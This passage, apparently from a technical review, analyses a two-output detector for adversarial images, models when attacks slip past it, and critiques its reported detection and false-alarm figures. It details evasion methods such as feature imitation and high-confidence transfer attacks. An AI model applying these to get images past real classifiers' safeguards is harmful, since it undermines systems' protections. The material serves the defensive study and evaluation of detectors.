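Other papers also make the second classifier different on purpose. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) pairs the classifier with a triplet network, which learns to place pictures of the same class close together instead of labelling them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* uses a second classifier with a transformed decision boundary, because adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to changes in the boundary where it curves sharply.

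By this standard, the two-output check looks weak. Its second prediction comes from the same network as the first and differs only in the last layer, whereas even a separate ResNet34 was too similar to VGG19. Wang and colleagues have to compensate for this similarity with the subtracted term in their loss, which Han and colleagues do not need.

*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues) compares the outputs of a plain classifier and a robust one, which is trained on pictures whose pixels are shuffled within small blocks using a secret key. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the plain classifier is 95.2% accurate and the robust one 91.6%. A third model takes both classifiers' logits, rather than their labels, and learns from examples to tell ordinary pictures from adversarial ones.

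Their detector had an AUC of 1.000 against PGD, an iterated version of FGSM, and 0.952 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 0.805 against FGSM itself. Osakabe and colleagues attribute this to FGSM being weak. The plain classifier still labelled 55.7% of the FGSM pictures correctly, so there was often little difference between the classifiers to detect. When they trained the detector on Carlini-Wagner examples alone, it classified 96.1% of a balanced set of ordinary and PGD pictures correctly, but only 55.3%, barely better than guessing, when FGSM pictures replaced the PGD ones.

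A detector trained on one attack can do well on a second and fail on a third. Wang and colleagues train their check output on FGSM examples, so it may fail on some other attacks.

#### A second task

A self-driving car often runs several vision tasks on each image, so its designers may be able to compare their outputs with little extra computation. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) compares the edges in the camera image with those in two outputs, one that assigns each pixel to a type of object and one that estimates its distance. This method detected up to 100% of strong attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images.

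In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compare the boxes that one model draws around objects with another model's outlines of their exact shapes. A box and an outline are consistent if they overlap enough and have the same label. For each model, Chen and colleagues compute the share of its detections that have a consistent partner, then combine the two shares into a score between 0 and 1. They flag an image if the score falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 produced false alarms, and one of 0.2 missed attacks. The label table does not offer this trade-off.

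They tested 30 pairs of models on street scenes, attacking one model of each pair at a time. The best pairs, with an AUC of 99.9%, were pairs of similar models, the reverse of what Han and colleagues found. The attacks did transfer between similar models. In one case an attack on the box-drawing model cut the outlining model's precision score from 19.8 to 1.5. But the attacks damaged the two models in different ways, so their outputs showed different objects in different places, and the detector caught the mismatch.

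The two results are compatible because the checks differ in how much has to match. A street scene may contain dozens of objects, and two models that both fail are unlikely to report the same false ones. When two classifiers both fail on a CIFAR-10 picture, there are only nine wrong labels they can output, and two similar classifiers will often output the same one. The two-output check has the disadvantages of both designs, since its outputs share nearly all their layers and it compares only one pair of labels.

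#### A second look with the same model

Some detectors need no second output or model. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, add noise to a picture and compare the model's predictions before and after. Adversarial pictures often lie close to a decision boundary, so the right amount of noise changes their labels but not those of ordinary pictures. The detector needs two queries per picture and no access to the model's weights. On six commercial services, it caught about 80% of adversarial examples with 5% false alarms.

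*Two out of Three (ToT)* (2025) describes a system that derives further predictions from the original one and answers only when at least two of three agree. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures inconsistencies between the layers of a single network and needs only ordinary pictures for calibration, so there is no need to guess which attacks to train on.

Detection rates from these papers are hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues, because a detector can always catch more attacks by rejecting more ordinary pictures. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, and the figures for commercial services are for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The label table has a single false-alarm rate on each dataset, so a fair comparison would need the other detectors set to those rates.

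## Working out what an attack on one output guarantees

Whether an unaware attacker gets past the check depends on how the check output behaves on the pictures his attack produces.

### The pictures an attack can reach

Fix a photograph, a distance limit ε and a target label t, and call every picture within ε of the photograph an allowed input. Then let

- S_t be the allowed inputs whose main label is t, and
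- A_t be the pictures in S_t whose check label is m(t).

The system reports t for an allowed input only if the picture is in A_t.

The attacker minimises a loss L(Z(x), t), and if the attack works it ends somewhere in S_t. The loss depends on the picture only through the main logits, so two pictures with the same main logits have the same loss, even if only one is in A_t. The point in S_t where the search ends depends on the starting point, the step size, κ and any random choices. Let R be the set of pictures at which a particular attack could end. The attack guarantees acceptance only if every picture in R is in A_t.

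Wang and colleagues are right that nothing in the attacker's loss ensures this. But the defender has a guarantee only if R and A_t have no picture in common, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose an attack is equally likely to end at any of 100 pictures in S_t. The attacker gets through 99% of the time if 99 of them are in A_t, and 1% of the time if only one is. He "cannot guarantee" success in either case, although the check in the first case is almost worthless.

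The 2018 version of the paper skips this step and concludes directly after the "cannot guarantee" argument that "Grey-box attack is then detected by our architecture." It also describes the attack as producing an example that "only changes the output through Z", although the pixels affect both outputs through the shared layers.

The defender would have a stronger guarantee if A_t were empty, because no allowed input would then pass as t and even a fully informed attacker could not find one. The attacker's ignorance affects only R, not whether A_t is empty.

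S_t may also be empty if ε is too small for any allowed input to get the label t. This is less likely with large pictures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) measures how much change a targeted attack needs as the number of input values grows, and finds that targeted examples become easier to make, although some target labels still need more change than others. A large picture probably also makes it easier to satisfy both outputs at once, but the experiments involve only one output.

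The undetected success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(main label is t) × P(check label is m(t), given that the main label is t).

We can call the second factor the match rate. An attack that makes no random choices always gives the same result for a given photograph and target, so its match rate is a share of photograph-target pairs rather than of repeated tries. For a strong attacker who has the weights, the first factor is close to 1, so the product of the two factors is close to the match rate.

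### Three kinds of dependence

#### An independent check label

Suppose the check label on an altered picture is independent of the main label and equally likely to be any of the k classes. The match rate is then 1/k whatever the table contains, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. An attacker who alters seven CIFAR-10 photographs would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would take 693 photographs to reach an even chance.

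A check that was independent in this way on ordinary pictures would be unusable, because with ten classes it would refuse 90% of them. Independence is not very plausible on altered pictures either. The check output gave the original photograph of class y the label m(y), and a slight alteration that hardly affects the check output will not change that label. If no two classes share a check label, the system then refuses the picture every time, so a check output that the attack does not affect is better for the defender than one that responds at random.

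#### A check label that follows the main label

At the other extreme, the check label is always the partner of the main label. A_t then equals S_t, so every successful attack on the main output is guaranteed to pass the check, even though the attacker does not know about it.

Two outputs on the same hidden layer may come close to this unless something in the training makes them differ. *Neural Collapse* (2022) reviews a pattern in the last hidden layer of trained classifiers: the features of each class concentrate around their average, the output weights line up with these averages, and the network in effect gives a picture the label of the class with the nearest average. Two outputs that learn to separate the same classes would line up with the same averages, whatever names the defender gives their labels.

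An attack disturbs this pattern, but that may not help the defender. According to *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), adversarial changes make the features of standardly trained networks "leap" from one class average towards another, where they cluster less tightly than the features of genuine pictures. If the features land near the average of class t, two outputs that both choose the nearest average will both give the label for t. The outputs can disagree more easily when the features land between averages.

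The angle between the two outputs' weights roughly measures how closely changes in one output follow changes in the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, study a score w·h, where h is the list of hidden features and w the weights. The most effective small change to h is in the direction of w. They calculate that in a second network, whose features are a rotated version of the first's, the same change has cos θ times the effect, where θ is the angle between w and the rotated weights.

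The same formula works for two outputs on one layer if the check output's weights, scaled to the same length, replace the rotated ones. If the two sets of weights pointed in unrelated directions in a layer of 512 features, the check score would typically move only about 3.5% as much as the main score, and the check label would rarely change. If they pointed the same way, both scores would move equally. For unrelated weights to work on ordinary pictures, though, the layer would have to hold the class information twice, in separate features.

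#### Outputs trained to diverge

If the check output never gives m(y) on altered pictures of class y, as its training encourages, and is spread evenly over the other labels, the match rate is 1/(k − 1). For ten classes that is 11.1%, slightly worse for the defender than a random label. Training has to do more than this to be useful. It may well do so, but the result depends on the altered pictures the defender uses.

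In the basic design, the main label is t when t's logit exceeds the other nine, which gives nine linear inequalities on the 512 features. Requiring the check label to be m(t) adds nine more. The system accepts an input as t exactly when its features satisfy all 18, but the unaware attacker's loss covers only the first nine.

Training on FGSM examples moves the boundaries of the check regions near where those examples land. Another attack may reach features that no training example came near, and its match rate there could be anything from 0 to 1. The only way to find out for a given attack is to measure its detection rate.

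### How a stronger attack can match by accident

An invented model with three classes, A, B and C, shows how the match can depend on the strength of the attack.

The main output takes its scores directly from three features, h = (h_A, h_B, h_C). The check output also uses three other features, u = (u_A, u_B, u_C), which the main output ignores. Its score for m(c) is

λh_c + (1 − λ)u_c,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The larger λ is, the more the check depends on the features that the attacker manipulates. A real network has plenty of room for features like u. Ten main logits computed from 512 features leave at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any of those logits.

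A genuine picture of A has h = (1, 0, 0) and u = (1, 0, 0). An attack of strength s, from 0 to 1, changes h to (1 − s, s, 0) and leaves u alone. The main label changes from A to B when s exceeds 0.5. The check scores are

- m(A): λ(1 − s) + (1 − λ) = 1 − λs
- m(B): λs
- m(C): 0

The check label therefore changes to m(B) only when λs > 1 − λs, which means s > 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.8, s has to exceed 0.625. With λ = 0.4, it would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible.

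| Strength s | Main label | Scores for m(A) and m(B), λ = 0.8 | Result | Scores for m(A) and m(B), λ = 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 0.76, 0.24 | accepted as A | 0.88, 0.12 | accepted as A |
| 0.55 | B | 0.56, 0.44 | refused | 0.78, 0.22 | refused |
| 0.70 | B | 0.44, 0.56 | accepted as B | 0.72, 0.28 | refused |
| 1.00 | B | 0.20, 0.80 | accepted as B | 0.60, 0.40 | refused |

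An attacker controls s through κ. On the main output, B leads A by s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, and the Carlini-Wagner attack continues until this lead reaches κ. A match therefore requires κ > 1/λ − 1, which is 0.25 for λ = 0.8. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the main label changes, and the check catches it for every λ below 1. With κ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, the system accepts every picture the attack makes. Neither attacker knows of the check, but the one using κ = 0.3 may have raised it only to make his examples transfer better, and he passes the check as a side effect.

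If λ is 0.5 or less, no amount of confidence helps. Wang and colleagues' results on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures suggest that their equivalent of λ is fairly high, since the check output repeats, in its own labels, at least 85% of the main output's mistakes. The two outputs may well share less on altered pictures, because the training separates them there.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in real networks in 2016. They made a targeted example by attacking four ImageNet networks together, then moved the photograph in the attack's direction and in a random one, and mapped where each network gave the target label. The regions of the four networks lined up well. A fifth network, which they had not attacked, also had a region for the target label, much smaller but with almost the same centre. A picture would therefore have to be near the centre of the first four regions, not just inside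 them, to get the target label from all five networks.

In the same model, training the outputs to diverge can backfire. Suppose that training changes u to (0, 0, 1) whenever someone alters a picture of A. This lowers the check score for m(A), as the defender intended. The scores for m(A), m(B) and m(C) become λ(1 − s), λs and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, m(C) scores only 0.2, and m(B) is highest once s exceeds 0.5, so the system accepts even the weak attacks that it used to refuse. With λ = 0.4, m(C) scores 0.6 and is always highest, but the check already caught every attack in that case.

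Assuming that the attack leaves u unchanged favours the defender, because if the alteration also moved u towards B, a weaker attack would be enough for a match.

### Imitating the features of a real example

An attacker can also aim for the hidden features of a genuine picture instead of a label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and co-workers that works this way. The attacker chooses a source picture, a guide picture from another class and a hidden layer, and needs no target label. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the objective as

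minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x_guide)‖², with no pixel of x more than δ from the source,

where φ(x) is the list of features that the chosen layer computes.

Suppose the attacker alters a picture until its features at the last hidden layer exactly match those of a guide picture of class B. Both outputs compute their logits from those features, so each gives the altered picture the same logits as the guide. If the system accepts the guide as B, it accepts the altered picture as B too. On CIFAR-10, the system accepts about 96% of ordinary pictures, so the attacker would rarely pick a guide that fails the check.

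No change to the label table or to the check output's weights can prevent this, because the last hidden layer contains nothing that distinguishes the altered picture from the genuine one. The gradient lock unit does not help either, because it uses only the two sets of logits.

An imperfect imitation can still produce the guide's check label. If the two sets of features are a distance r apart, the gap between check logits i and j changes by at most r times the length of w′_i − w′_j, where w′_i and w′_j are the weights that produce those logits. The check label stays the same as the guide's if, for every other label, this bound is smaller than the guide's lead over that label. An attacker who does not know of the check cannot calculate the bound, but he still has good reason to make r small.

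Whether he can make it small enough depends on δ. Sabour and co-workers turned the features of their altered pictures back into images, and these looked like the guide pictures, so the imitation was fairly close. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) presents a similar attack, which can target the features of a chosen picture or any other list of features. An attacker could use it to target the average features of a class, where genuine pictures are common and the two outputs should usually match.

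Even ordinary targeted attacks imitate the target class to some extent. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the features of adversarial ImageNet pictures with those of real pictures from the original and target classes. Most of the adversarial pictures were much closer to the target class than the two classes are to each other on average. This is a reason to expect some accidental matches, though those networks had no second output trained to disagree.

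An attacker who matches images' features at one layer will find it harder to fool a check that takes its features from an earlier layer or a separate network. The images may still differ in all the layers before the matched one.

### With the weights or only a substitute

An attacker who has the network's weights can confirm that his picture is in S_t before he sends it. If the main label is wrong, he can raise κ or start again without anyone noticing. He should run this test on the saved image file, because saving rounds the pixel values. An attack with κ = 0 ends so close to the boundary that rounding could change the label. Wang, Ge and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark covers transfer attacks, recommend saving the pictures first for a similar reason. They found that several studies test examples that no image file could store exactly.

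Even this confirmation is unreliable in the complete two-output design, because the multiplied logits decide the label and a copy without the check output cannot reproduce them.

An attacker with only a substitute can confirm that the substitute gives his picture the label t, but he does not know whether the real main output will do the same. His undetected success rate also depends on the match rate. If 40% of his examples get the label t from the real main output and half of those match, his undetected success rate is 20%.

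*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by defining targeted transfer as the probability that a black-box classifier, drawn at random from some population, gives the target label. A large margin makes transfer more likely but not certain. Suppose the target label leads by a margin γ on a reference classifier, and the margin on a randomly drawn classifier differs from γ by Δ on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability of transfer is at least 1 − Δ/γ. With γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, it is at least 80%.

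An attacker with a substitute can do better against the check than one with the weights if he uses a more forceful attack. In the three-class model with λ = 0.8, an attacker who has the weights and uses κ = 0 always changes the main label, but the check always catches him. Suppose an attacker with a substitute uses a more forceful attack, and his examples reach strengths spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 on the real network. A quarter of them fail to change the main label, but 44% exceed 0.625 and pass the check. The attacker with the weights could also have used a more forceful attack, but he had no reason to because he did not know about the check.

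### How well chosen labels transfer

In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, pictures altered to make one network give a chosen label almost never made another network give that label. The chosen labels were far in meaning from the true ones, and the other four networks gave them in 0% to 4% of cases. Counting an attack as successful if the chosen label was among the second network's five most likely labels raised the highest rate only to 10%, and larger changes to the pictures did not help.

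They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, so a step that works on one network does little on another. When they attacked four networks together, the fifth gave the target label in 11% of cases if it was GoogLeNet, 24% if it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% if it was one of three versions of ResNet. The changes to the images were larger than before, with a root mean square of about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale. Clarifai gave only 2% of the examples made on VGG-16 alone a label close in meaning to the target.

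Targeted transfer was already much easier on MNIST. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, 2017) tested an attacker who could not query the target and had only 150 labelled digits, 100 for training a substitute and 50 for validating it. The target network gave the attacker's chosen label to 66% of the examples when the attacker could change about a tenth of the pixels, and to 78% when the limit was a fifth. A chosen label is easier to produce when there are ten classes rather than 1,000, and the digits are simple enough that even a poorly trained substitute learns much the same distinctions as the target.

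The attacker's substitute does not need the same labels as the target. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes targeted attacks on networks whose classes did not overlap with the substitute's. The attacks used the features of related classes that the substitute was trained on. The check output is a less extreme case, because it separates the same classes as the main output under different names, and an attack that works through features does not depend on the names.

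Gupta and colleagues (2025) experimented on networks that were much more alike. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points, and looked for a single pattern of changes that would make the networks classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class. The pattern worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not attacked as on those they had. Attacking more networks at once made little difference, presumably because each was already a good stand-in for the others. The smallest limit on the change to each pixel was 0.25, which is very large if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

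They then changed the hidden features directly instead of the pixels and copied the same change into the other networks, where it mostly failed. Each network had arranged its features differently. The two outputs of Wang and colleagues' defence lack this protection because they share one set of features.

By 2026, targeted attacks had also improved a great deal on ImageNet. Wang, Ge and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 pictures, with 300 steps and a limit of 16/255 per pixel, and tried them on seven other undefended networks. L2T, which transforms the picture before computing each gradient, did best, with success rates from 41.5% on ViT, a vision transformer, to 93.6% on Visformer. An older attack that optimises a cropped part of the picture along with the whole reached 100% on ResNet-50 but at most 13.6% on the other seven, so success on other networks still depends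 heavily on the choice of attack.

The tables for targeted attacks almost certainly count only the chosen label as a success, although the benchmark's formula counts any wrong label. Counting any wrong label would make these figures much less impressive. On an adversarially trained network, nearly all the targeted attacks score between 0% and 0.2%, while even a plain FGSM attack scores 40% in the untargeted tables.

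L2T produced the chosen label on the adversarially trained network in only 0.2% of cases. Three other defences held it below 3%, but a fifth, which removes noise from the picture first, let 86.8% through. The two-output network also trains on adversarial examples, but apparently with much less effect. In the 2018 version of Wang and colleagues' paper, untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples made on a substitute with κ = 40 cut this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.0%, compared with 8.9% for the undefended network. An attacker who transfers confident examples can still make the main output wrong, and the defence then has to rely on the check.

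## Measuring how often an unaware attacker is caught

To find out how often an unaware attacker gets a matching pair, the defender has to run the attack and count the results.

### The four outcomes

The tester copies the network without its check output, or trains a substitute, and attacks the main logits as if there were no defence. The tester then saves the altered pictures as image files and submits each one to the full system once. The attack must not use the system's replies, because an attacker who learns from refusals is no longer unaware of the defence.

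Each picture then has one of four outcomes:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong main label | Undetected success | Successful attack, caught |
| Right main label | Failed attack, let through | Failed attack, refused anyway |

The undetected success rate is the number of pictures accepted with a wrong label, divided by the number of attempts. It matters most to a defender because the other three outcomes never make the system act on a wrong label. Refusing a failed attack raises the detection rate, but the picture would have done no harm if the system had accepted it.

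A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. The tester should count other wrong labels separately, because they are still errors. For example, if the attacker wanted a picture of a dog to be labelled a cat, and it is accepted as a ship, the attack has failed but the classifier is still wrong.

The choice of starting photographs also affects the measured success rate. The main output of Wang and colleagues' system mislabels about 22.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs without the check rejecting them. If the tester includes these, an untargeted "attack" that changes nothing has an undetected success rate of about 22.6%. The tester should start only from photographs that the defended system accepts and labels correctly.

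The evaluator must state whether the attacker's success rate is a share of all attempts or only of the images submitted. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can test images on his own copy and submit only those that fool it. If 400 of 1,000 images fail on the copy and the defended system accepts 60 of the other 600 with the wrong label, he succeeds in 6% of attempts but 10% of submissions.

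*Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports something close to an undetected success rate for particle-physics data. It corrects the fooling ratio, the share of attacks that fool the classifier, by removing the attacks that a detector caught. The corrected ratio was about 0.05 to 0.08.

### Why accuracy and detection rate are not enough

Papers on detectors often report two figures for attacked pictures: the accuracy a, which is the share with the right main label, and the detection rate d, which is the share that the system refuses. Many different combinations of the four outcomes give the same two figures. Suppose two systems each face 1,000 attacks:

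| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, accepted | 20 | 280 |
| Wrong label, refused | 380 | 120 |
| Right label, accepted | 280 | 20 |
| Right label, refused | 320 | 580 |

Both systems have an accuracy of 60% and a detection rate of 70%, but the undetected success rate is 2% for A and 28% for B. In general, the two figures only show that the undetected success rate u satisfies

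max(0, 1 − a − d) ≤ u ≤ min(1 − a, 1 − d).

Here u could be anything from 0 to 30%. The range is narrower when nearly every attack changes the main label, because then nearly every accepted picture is an undetected success.

The two-output check could realistically behave like System B, because the training loss rewards the network for giving an altered picture the right main label and a check label that does not match it. A network that learned to do both perfectly would label every such picture correctly and also reject it. Its detection rate would be 100%, but that would not show whether the check could catch a successful attack.

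### The 2018 results

In the 2018 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report the following detection rates for three attacks whose authors did not design them to get past the check:

| Attack | MNIST, with weights | MNIST, substitute only | CIFAR-10, with weights | CIFAR-10, substitute only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.7% | 99.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 94.4% | 95.2% | 72.6% | 71.6% |
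| DeepFool | 95.2% | 97.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |

Access to the weights changed the detection rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the largest change was for DeepFool on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the change was one point or less, which could easily be chance if each iterated attack used 1,000 pictures, as in the 2020 version.

This is roughly as expected, because the attacker ignores the check output in both cases. The weights should still make it much easier for him to change the main label, but the detection rate does not reflect this because it includes both failed and successful attacks.

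On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the attacked pictures passed the check, and it is unclear how many of these the network mislabelled. The 2018 version reports an accuracy of about 85% for iterated gradient sign and DeepFool, so at most about 15% of the pictures attacked with those methods could have fooled the network undetected. But the 85% figure seems doubtful, because the same network labels only about 76% of ordinary pictures correctly, and an attack should not make it more accurate.

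Wang and colleagues may have compared the labels of the altered pictures with the network's labels for the originals, rather than with the true labels. They mention such a comparison in the 2020 version, which gives accuracies for attacks from a substitute of 62.5% for iterated gradient sign and 71.3% for DeepFool. If those figures also apply to the 2018 pictures, every picture that passed could have had a wrong label.

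The same problem is easier to see on MNIST. In the 2020 version, the main output correctly labels about 96% of the examples from each of the three attacks when the attacker has only a substitute. Combining those accuracies with the 2018 detection rates gives a rough upper limit on the match rate for wrongly labelled pictures.

| Attack, substitute only | Wrong main label | Accepted | Highest possible match rate |
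|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.8% | 0.9% | 24% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 4.2% | 4.8% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 3.7% | 2.3% | 62% |

A check that misses every successful attack could still have a detection rate of 95.2% against iterated gradient sign. The undetected success rate would still be low, at 4.2% or less, but this would be due to the adversarial training that protects the main output.

All three attacks were untargeted, although the "cannot guarantee" argument is about an attacker who wants a particular label. Using untargeted attacks probably favours the defender, because DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary, while a targeted attack with a high κ goes further and is more likely to produce a match by accident.

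FGSM is also the attack that Wang and colleagues used to train the check, and it has the highest detection rate in every column. In the abstract of the 2020 version, they claim that the defence detects up to 98.7% of "high confidence" adversarial examples. That number appears to be the 2018 result for FGSM on MNIST, although FGSM takes a single step and has no confidence setting.

### Carlini-Wagner attacks in the 2020 version

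For the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues replaced these detection tests with Carlini-Wagner attacks, using κ from 0 to 40. For each value of κ, they mixed 1,000 adversarial examples with 1,000 ordinary pictures and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of refused pictures that are adversarial. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of adversarial pictures that the system refuses.

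With a substitute, precision was above 95% and recall above 80% on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 precision was above 75% and recall above 95%. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the attacks in this test were targeted.

The results for κ = 40 are probably the best evidence that the check works against an unaware attacker. On CIFAR-10, the main output was only 10.0% accurate on untargeted examples made with this setting, so about 90% of them succeeded. If the check rejected at least 95% of similar pictures, the undetected success rate was at most 5% and the match rate at most 5.6%. On MNIST, the main output was 12.6% accurate. If the check's recall there was close to its lower limit of 80%, the undetected success rate was between 7.4% and 20%.

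At low κ, recall mostly reflects how often the check refuses failed attacks. The attack's success rate against the defended network was below 20% for κ below 10, so with a recall of 95%, at least three quarters of the examples were failed attacks that the check refused.

Even a 5% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who sends 14 altered photographs has about an even chance of getting at least one through if the attempts are independent.

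Giving the attacker an exact copy of the main classifier as the substitute tests the "cannot guarantee" argument most directly, because adversarial training then no longer stops the attack and the defence depends on the check. Wang and colleagues describe precision and recall as high and say that κ made little difference. If the check output mostly followed the main output, a more confident attack should eventually have produced many matching pairs. It apparently did not, which suggests that the training separated the two outputs on these pictures.

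The difference in CIFAR-10 recall is still surprising. The 2018 check refused only about 74% of DeepFool examples, against more than 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples in 2020. One would expect similar rates, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 both look for a very small change that alters the label. Wang and colleagues may have trained a better network by 2020, but they do not explain the difference.

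#### A precision that does not fit the false-alarm rate

The CIFAR-10 precision of 75% also seems too low. With a recall of 95% and the published false-alarm rate of 3.92%, the check would refuse 950 of 1,000 adversarial pictures and about 39 of 1,000 ordinary ones, which gives a precision of 96%. A precision of 75% would require about 317 false alarms, or a false-alarm rate of 32%.

Although 96% is above 75%, "above 75%" would be an odd description unless some of the values were much closer to 75%. Even a precision of 85% would mean a false-alarm rate of 17%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, because if the true rate were 3.92%, a sample of 1,000 pictures would rarely have more than about 55 false alarms.

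The MNIST figures show the same discrepancy, but it is smaller. A false-alarm rate of 0.09% should produce about one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary pictures, which gives a precision of 99.9% at 80% recall. A precision of 95% would require 42 false alarms in the same 1,000 pictures.

One possible reason is that the two tests treated misclassified ordinary pictures differently. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) notes that detectors commonly flag such pictures as adversarial. If the 3.92% covers only ordinary pictures that the main output labels correctly, and the check refuses all the misclassified ones, a sample of 1,000 ordinary pictures would contain about 235 misclassified pictures and 30 other false alarms. Precision would then be 78%, which fits rather well.

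This conflicts with the published accuracy of 76.5%, which implies that the check misses most of the main output's mistakes. At least one of these figures probably doesn't measure what it appears to. Until someone repeats the experiment, a defender should not rely on the false-alarm rate of 3.92%.

### When attacks are rare

A test set that is half adversarial makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be on a real service. If a share π of all inputs are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is

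πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the check would raise 95 real alarms and about 3,916 false ones per 100,000 inputs, using the more favourable CIFAR-10 figures (d = 95%, f = 3.92%). Only about 2.4% of the alarms would be real.

| Attacks among all inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% |

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. If the true false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 were 32%, as a precision of 75% implies, 0.3% of alarms would be real. On MNIST, with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, 47% of alarms would be real. For half of the CIFAR-10 alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

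This affects how the defender can respond to an alarm, but does not change an attacker's chance of getting through. Refusing a picture and asking the user for another may be tolerable when most alarms are false, but blocking the user's account would not be.

Measuring a detector by its accuracy has the same weakness. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) tests its detector on 1,800 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,800 adversarial ones, 200 from each of nine attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm would be 50% accurate on this set and 99.9% accurate on a service where one input in 1,000 is an attack, though it would catch no attacks in either case.

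Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, including at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate so that readers can compare detectors. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 95% of attacks at that false-alarm rate would still raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Other detectors against the same attacker

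In their 2017 tests of unaware attackers, Carlini and Wagner used only targeted attacks, which they generated with their own method. These attacks are closer to those in the "cannot guarantee" argument than the untargeted attacks of 2018 are.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% detected | 70% detected at 40% false alarms |
| Separate network that labels pictures ordinary or adversarial | 98% detected | 70% detected at 40% false alarms |
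| Detector attached to the classifier's inner layers | not tested | 81% detected at 28% false alarms |
| First stage of a detector using statistics of inner layers | 62% detected at 37% false alarms | 56% detected at 40% false alarms |
| Disagreement when the network randomly drops some units | 75% detected | 95% detected |

The network with the extra class shows why all four outcomes matter. It missed 1.5% of the attacks on MNIST but labelled half of those correctly, so the undetected success rate was about 0.75%.

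That network and the separate detector did very well on MNIST and badly on CIFAR-10. With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 40%, an alarm is only 1.75 times as likely for an adversarial image as for an ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner treat this as a failure, though the detectors' designers had not claimed success on CIFAR-10.

Some detectors relied on peculiarities of MNIST. One looked for unusual values in a picture's later principal components, which describe patterns that hardly vary among ordinary pictures. On MNIST these patterns mostly involve the border pixels, which are nearly always black in genuine digits and slightly brighter in adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

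Another detector estimated how typical a picture's hidden features were of its class. It caught the attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial picture looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. A statistical test that compares whole sets of pictures could not distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures from 10,000 ordinary ones.

The choice of attack mattered just as much. The detector attached to the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with a 28% false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend against testing a detector only on FGSM or JSMA, because most detectors that catch those attacks fail against stronger ones.

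By these standards, 95% recall with 3.92% false alarms would be an excellent result for the two-output check on CIFAR-10. With the same recall but false alarms nearer 32%, the check would be closer to the detector that caught 81% with 28% false alarms.

### Why the test is necessary but weak

A detector that fails to catch unaware attackers will also fail against better-informed ones, so a defender should test for this first. The test takes little work because the tester can reuse standard attack software.

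Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the attack images come from a search that made no attempt to avoid detection. The two detectors that caught 98% or more of the attacks on MNIST also failed completely when Carlini and Wagner attacked them with full knowledge of the defence. *Learning to Verify* (2026) makes the general point that a detector may seem effective against fixed attacks on the classifier but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in his objective.

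Recent papers often take their main detection rates from attacks on the classifier alone. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) proposes a detector that examines how an input affects the gradients of the network's weights. It reports detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that include Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

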